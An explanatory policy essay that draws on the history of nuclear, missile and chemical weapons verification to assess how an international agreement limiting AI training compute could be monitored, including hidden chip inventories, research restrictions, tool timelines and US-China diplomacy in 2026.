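In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They expected tests in the atmosphere to be fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because the shaking they cause resembles that of a small earthquake. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the first experts had data from only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). The experts recommended about 170 monitoring stations, which they expected to identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest.

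Within months, new American tests seemed to show the same network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like 5-kiloton explosions. The physicist Albert Latter added that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity, an evasion method called decoupling, might make its signal up to 300 times weaker.

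The number of inspections became the main dispute. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three.

Daley's War on the Rocks article points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. A rough calculation shows why science could not settle it. By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size they were most concerned about. If inspectors chose among these at random,

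chance of inspecting a secret test = inspections per year ÷ unidentified events per year

If one of 12 events were a secret test, seven inspections chosen at random would have a 58% chance of finding it, and three would have a 25% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But Kennedy could not calculate whether a 25% chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev.

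In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested a way around the deadlock. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole country and ask for two or three more that it could use only in those areas. This would have given inspectors more access where they were least likely to expose military secrets.

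The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Better seismology and the Joint Verification Experiment

The scientific problem turned out to be much smaller than the negotiators had thought. The US government raised its spending on seismology from about $0.7 million a year to roughly the $18 million that an expert panel had recommended, and built about 125 standardized stations around the world. Researchers found that earthquakes usually produce much larger surface waves than explosions whose other waves are equally strong. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what Washington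 had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 170-station network. The number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that looked like 5-kiloton explosions was close to zero, compared with the earlier estimate of 100 to 500.

Measuring the size of a test remained controversial. In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The same explosion shakes distant instruments more strongly from the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, than from Nevada, because the rock is different. Richards and Zavales give these relations, with yield in kilotons:

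Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

A permitted 150-kiloton Soviet test would register at magnitude 6.1. An analyst who wrongly used the magnitude-yield relation for Nevada would estimate about 470 kilotons and accuse Moscow of a flagrant violation. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed false claims of Soviet cheating to errors of this kind.

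Critics of the treaty had a different explanation, that distant seismometers were too inaccurate. *Test ban compliance*, published in *Science*, made this argument and described an American alternative, CORRTEX, which takes measurements at the test site. Van der Vink and Paine reply that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismology because they wanted testing to continue.

The governments resolved the dispute by experiment. In 1988 they set off one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, and scientists from the two countries measured both explosions on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Scientists had argued for years about the correction for Soviet rock, and access to the site let them check it directly. The governments ratified the treaty in December 1990, sixteen years after signing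 it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes the ratification to the experiment's success.

### The monitoring network and North Korea

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans underground tests too. It has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. But 307 of the 337 planned facilities in its monitoring network were operating in February 2026, according to CTBTO (2026), the organization that runs them. The facilities record vibrations in the ground and sound in the oceans and air, and test the air for radioactive material. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

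The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. According to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test*, 22 stations picked up the first test, 61 the second and 96 the third, partly because the network had grown and partly because the third explosion was larger.

Proving that an explosion was nuclear is harder than detecting it. A Canadian station detected radioactive xenon two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material. It also mentions that North Korea might have faked the test with ordinary explosives. An on-site inspection might have settled the question, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspections only once it is in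 force.

In a newer dispute over a much smaller event, US officials in February 2026 accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, with a magnitude of about 2.75 (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). CTBTO's network had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far too small for CTBTO to identify their cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test and concluded that if there was one, China must have used decoupling. Governments are still arguing, as they did in 1963, about how to verify underground tests, but the explosions now in dispute are at least 40 times smaller than the 20-kiloton ones that worried American negotiators in 1959.

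### Enrichment: smaller plants and wider inspections

Gas centrifuges made uranium enrichment harder to detect by satellite. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher share. The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. One of them, K-25 in Tennessee, was about half a mile long and needed enormous amounts of electricity, and a plant like that would be hard for satellites to miss. Centrifuges separate the isotopes by spinning the gas. Modern ones use about a fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion for the same enrichment, and the hall that houses them can look like an ordinary industrial building. Iran's Fordow plant, which American, British and French leaders exposed in 2009, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges in halls under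 a mountain.

The rules for inspectors had a separate weakness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally checked only the nuclear facilities that a country declared. Iraq accepted these inspections but still came close to building a bomb by using secret sites. The IAEA learned how far Iraq had got only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors gained much wider access. Iraq had relied mainly on an older electromagnetic method that needs large equipment and a lot of power, so centrifuges do not explain why inspectors missed the program.

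Iraq's near success persuaded governments to give the IAEA more authority. Under the Additional Protocol, which the agency approved in 1997, countries must also report related activities such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces for particles of nuclear material. Enrichment tends to leave such particles behind, and a laboratory can tell from a few of them how enriched the uranium is. Sampling partly compensates for the small size of centrifuge plants, but only once inspectors know where to look.

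The IAEA still has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret facilities, according to Baker, and relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. The protocol is also voluntary. More than half of the countries without nuclear weapons had accepted it when Baker wrote, but many had not.

Baker finds no known major failure of the IAEA's system in countries with the protocol, or of the strongest verification systems for missiles and nuclear tests. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because only a few serious violations are known to have been attempted, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

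### Missiles: access won and lost

The first Soviet-American limits on nuclear missiles, the SALT I agreements of 1972, relied on satellites and other remote sensing for verification. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images because silos are large and stay in one place, but they could not tell from the images how many warheads a missile carried.

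On-site inspection began with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single forbidden missile proves a violation. Inspectors mostly counted and measured, and some kept permanent watch at the gates of missile assembly plants.

Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping make the INF Treaty possible. But counting and measuring needed little new technology. The larger change was political. The Soviet government under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, accepted inspections that earlier leaders had refused.

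Inspectors' access continued to grow. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the first treaty to let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

This access ended when both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a later assessment in which the United States could conclude only that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Inspectors who could open a missile and count its warheads might have reduced that doubt.

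New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on U.S. or Russian strategic weapons. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not respond before the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The Trump administration wants a new treaty and considers one impossible without China (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that Washington and Moscow had agreed to keep talking. Both countries' satellites are much better than they were in 1972, but they still cannot replace an inspector looking at the warheads.

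### Chemical weapons: large stocks and small laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified that these stocks were destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023. Verification was slow and expensive but technically simple, because inspectors knew where the weapons were and could watch them being destroyed.

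Verification was harder in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But it repeatedly amended its declaration, and OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the chemical weapons program, far more than Syria had declared.

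An attacker also needs much less of a chemical agent than an army does. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin it had made. The convention requires governments to report chemical plants whose output of certain substances exceeds set amounts, so it leaves out small producers, as a compute threshold does. Lower limits would cover many more laboratories doing legitimate work.

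Bans on biological weapons are even harder to verify. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which have few other uses, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no international verification system. Disputes over commercial secrets and export controls helped prevent one, and the overlap with ordinary industry made those disputes harder to resolve.

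### Why verification got easier or harder

Better sensors helped most where a violation always produced a signal. An underground explosion always shakes the ground, so seismologists only had to learn to distinguish that shaking from earthquakes. Hidden AI training always uses electricity and gives off heat, but hospitals and supermarkets do too, so those signals alone don't identify it.

Sensors and on-site inspections can partly replace each other. As seismology improved, American negotiators asked for fewer inspections. Sensors could not replace inspections of missile warheads, because no satellite could detect what was inside a missile, and verification improved or deteriorated with political relations between the countries. AI developers' computations pose the same problem, because no satellite can detect what a chip is calculating.

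The size of what a violator must hide can change too. Test bans became easier to monitor because seismometers improved while a nuclear explosion of a given yield remained as powerful as before. Centrifuges let a violator enrich uranium in a smaller plant, so inspectors needed wider access and better intelligence to compensate.

Shocks can change what governments will accept. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as evidence that a severe threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. The partial test ban followed ten months later, but it covered only tests that governments already believed they could monitor. Iraq's secret program led to stronger inspections, but the new rules took about six years. A frightening AI incident could likewise create support for an agreement long before anyone had the equipment to check it, and governments might then settle for the parts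 they could already verify.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These changes were slow.

| Subject | Starting point | Later step | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | First expert talks, 1958 | Treaty with a worldwide monitoring network, 1996 | 38 |
| Enrichment | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, 1970 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 27 |
| Missiles | Satellites only, 1972 | On-site inspections, 1987 | 15 |
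| Chemical weapons | Convention in force, 1997 | Last declared stocks destroyed, 2023 | 26 |

Even the shortest of these periods could be too long for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year for 15 years, a 100-day training run that now needs 29,000 H100s would need about 66 H100s.

The earlier closing-window example used a made-up rate of improvement in monitoring, but seismology provides a historical one. The smallest nuclear test that experts thought they could reliably identify fell from about 20 kilotons in 1959 to half a kiloton in 2026, halving every 12 or 13 years on average. The compute needed for a fixed AI capability halves in under eight months in the middle case. The comparison is rough, because the 1959 estimate was too pessimistic and much of the real improvement came within a decade. Even so, to keep pace, AI monitoring would have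 to improve many times faster than seismic monitoring, one of the most successful examples in arms control.

A threshold measured in chips would also go out of date faster than one measured in uranium. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, its estimate of what one bomb requires. Critics quoted by Baker think that between an eighth and half of that would be enough. If they are right, the IAEA could correct its figure once, and the new figure would still hold the following year. But algorithmic efficiency is growing threefold a year, so a fixed stock of chips becomes eight times as useful to a violator in less than two years.

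Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. They visit facilities every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to detect a diversion before a state could finish a weapon. Faster enrichment now lets a state turn the same uranium into weapons material sooner, and critics say this has made the intervals outdated.

AI also has far more civilian uses than missiles do. Nuclear energy has civilian uses too, and the IAEA has inspected power plants for decades. But reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons uranium around 90%, so inspectors can tell them apart by measuring. The same AI chips could train a forbidden model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and inspectors would find no physical difference in the chips afterward. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues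 that nuclear experts can check measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

The reasons to cooperate may also be different for AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A government that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept limits, even if inspectors could check them well.

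Baker is more optimistic about AI chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. States agreed to disclose their missile bases, so they could presumably disclose data centers too, and inspectors could protect trade secrets if engineers developed the right methods. He estimates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost no more than nuclear inspections, provided that states could not use consumer chips to get around the rules. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

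His conclusion depends on that preparation. He also assumes that a compute threshold would fall as algorithms improve, which would bring smaller and smaller sites under inspection. Nuclear inspectors never had to expand their work for that reason.

The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections, for example, began with research reactors and later covered every declared nuclear facility in a country. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI whose legal powers governments could extend quickly after a shock. AI inspectors would probably have much less time to find the gaps in their first system than the decades nuclear inspectors had.

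## How the starting date of an agreement changes what can be checked

An agreement that began in 2027 would leave fewer chips unregistered than one that began in 2030, and it could slow the trends that make violations cheaper. But most of the equipment needed to verify it would not exist yet.

### The opening inventory

Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter a monitoring regime when governments join it and declare them. A violator could still use any undeclared chips that inspectors miss.

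Of the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has not assigned to a particular owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further investigation might reduce the unexplained part to roughly a million chips.

A million chips is about 5% of the world's 20.2 million. If that share stayed the same while governments put off an agreement,

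unexplained chips at the start = 5% × all chips in existence at the start

The table treats today's chips as H100s. It assumes that the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's recent estimate, and that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year.

| Agreement starts | Unexplained H100-equivalents | Needed for a 100-day run (10^26 FLOP today) | Such runs the unexplained chips could do at once |
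|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 million | 29,000 | 34 |
| In one year | 2.5 million | 9,700 | 260 |
| In two years | 6.3 million | 3,200 | 1,900 |
| In three years | 16 million | 1,100 | 15,000 |

These are upper limits, since most unexplained chips probably belong to ordinary businesses.

Chips also fail, and owners scrap old ones, but this makes little difference while production grows quickly. If a fifth of all chips went out of use each year and factories made as many new ones as before, the three-year figure would be about 14 million instead of 16 million. Retirement matters more once tracking stops new chips from joining the hidden stock. If a fifth went out of use each year, a million hidden chips would shrink to about 330,000 in five years. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, but a violator has little reason to scrap chips that still work.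 At the failure rate of 0.45% a year reported by one American computing center, about 980,000 would still work after five years.

The unexplained share may rise above 5%. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they recognize the strategic importance of AI. Negotiations could also raise it, because a government that expects an inventory in two years can use that time to divert chips. Before talks begin, governments could make this harder by asking chipmakers, memory suppliers and packaging plants to preserve their records.

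### What an agreement could slow down

Better algorithms and faster chips come from research, which governments can restrict. Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would let a violator hide the same computing power in a site that uses less electricity

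Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The agreement would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models, which would limit what a developer could legally add to an open-weight model.

To estimate roughly how much research limits might help, suppose a ban cuts research effort to 10% of its earlier level, the top of the range Scher guessed, and progress slows in proportion. The compute needed for a capability would then fall by a factor of about 1.12 a year instead of 3, so a decade of progress under the ban would equal one year of progress today. The compute a violator needs would halve about every six years, while the smallest detectable site in the earlier example halves every three, so the window would never close.

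Progress might fall less than effort, because the remaining researchers could focus on the most promising ideas. If the ban only doubled the time each halving takes, the window in the example would close after about 6.5 years instead of 2.4.

A single discovery could also undo years of delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the restricted rate of progress, a factor of 1.12 a year, a gain of that size would take about 18 years.

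### Could inspectors check limits on research?

Relatively few people do frontier AI research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, partly by counting credited contributors, such as 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. They think only a few hundred of these people are critical. The wider pool includes about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and millions with basic technical knowledge.

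Under the proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former frontier researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments could also offer researchers other work, as they did for Soviet nuclear scientists in 1994 by setting up the International Science and Technology Center to keep them employed on peaceful projects.

Interviews would work better against large secret projects than small ones. Suppose officials interview 500 of the 5,000 researchers at random, and each member of a secret project who is interviewed has a 5% chance of giving it away. Then

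chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^(number of researchers in the project)

A project with 50 of these researchers would have a 22% chance of being exposed in each round of interviews, and one with ten would have a 5% chance. The 5% figure is invented, and a government could coach its researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

But research limits can be useful even if some people break them, because a violator would have fewer new methods to copy. The limits would probably slow the trend, though no government could count on them to prevent a secret breakthrough.

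They also have serious political drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to track researchers, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### How long the tools would take

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but they expect that violators could get around chip features and monitoring devices until research advances substantially.

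The dates below assume that serious work starts in January 2027. The last three rows use the estimates by Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues, and Ansari.

| Tool | Earliest likely date | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras and chip counts | 2027 | Governments must grant access |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | 2027 | People must be willing to talk |
| Chip registry and simple location checks | About 2028 | Chipmakers in both countries must take part |
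| A secured processor added to existing chips | 2029 or later | Installation comes after up to two years of design and testing |
| Checks on computation in data centers | About 2032 | Several research problems remain unsolved |
| Operation counts built into most chips | Mid-2032 to the end of 2034 | New chips must first enter wide use |

Negotiations can take longer than any of this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. If AI talks began in 2027 and took as long, every tool in the table could be ready by the time they ended in 2036. But if the compute needed for a given training run kept falling threefold a year, a run that now takes 29,000 H100s would need only one or two by then.

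A crisis might instead produce an agreement within a year, and inspectors would have little beyond what the first two rows of the table describe. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median estimates for when AI systems will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If the earlier dates are right, checks on data-center computation would arrive too late to help prevent that. Scher and Thiergart list projects that need an early start, including jointly trusted data centers, chips that can run models but not train them, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights.

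### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China took three years to get from their first high-level talks on AI dangers to a plan for an emergency channel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), those first talks were in California in 2023. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the next US administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

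The emergency channel was still not operational in mid-November, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, which would probably require technical staff.

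Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the United States has no federal law specifically requiring such reports. Its main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AISI. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

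These gaps would also affect a verification agreement. A government that does not hear about serious accidents at its own AI companies would struggle to give a rival a complete list of those companies' training runs.

Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip technology days earlier. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

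People inside the industry have also called for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for one to improve safety but warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Someone who holds both views will want proof that China is slowing down too.

Neither government seems close to accepting inspectors. But the American reversal over Mythos took only weeks, so political support for an agreement could appear much faster than engineers could build the equipment.

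### Starting early or waiting for better tools

The strongest argument for starting early, besides the smaller number of hidden chips, is that inspection would be easier. Scher and colleagues argue that checking whether somebody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is misusing an existing one. Inspectors can concentrate on large training runs if governments act before a dangerous model exists. After that, they must also examine what models are doing on ordinary servers, which intrudes more on companies and their customers.

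Early methods would be crude, however, and sometimes expensive. When inspectors cannot confirm what a group of chips is doing, Scher and colleagues' draft requires the owner to switch the chips off until the inspectors can. If a tenth of the world's leading AI chips, about two million, were switched off, the lost computing time would be worth about $35 billion a year at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Better monitoring devices would let more of those chips keep running.

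Governments might also lock in the wrong rules. For example, five months after Scher and colleagues published their draft, MIRI had to add the memory limit to close a loophole for scattered training. MIRI could make this change in a blog post, but once a treaty is in force, a government that benefits from such a loophole could refuse to close it.

Another weakness of this kind is that the draft's executive council, at first only the United States and China, must approve every short-notice inspection of a suspicious site by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion, but the inspectors would still not get in.

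Governments can reduce these risks by keeping technical details out of the main treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues would similarly put many details in annexes and let a technical body update the verification methods, though either the United States or China could veto a change. They also propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

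Waiting makes more sense for some parts of an agreement than for others. Engineers will know more in 2030 about which monitoring devices work, so a treaty signed before then should not commit governments to a particular design. But the opening inventory of chips gets harder every year, and governments can begin it without a treaty by registering chips at home and collecting intelligence on chips abroad. If nobody keeps good records of where chips went in 2027, inspectors who arrive in 2030 may be unable to find out.
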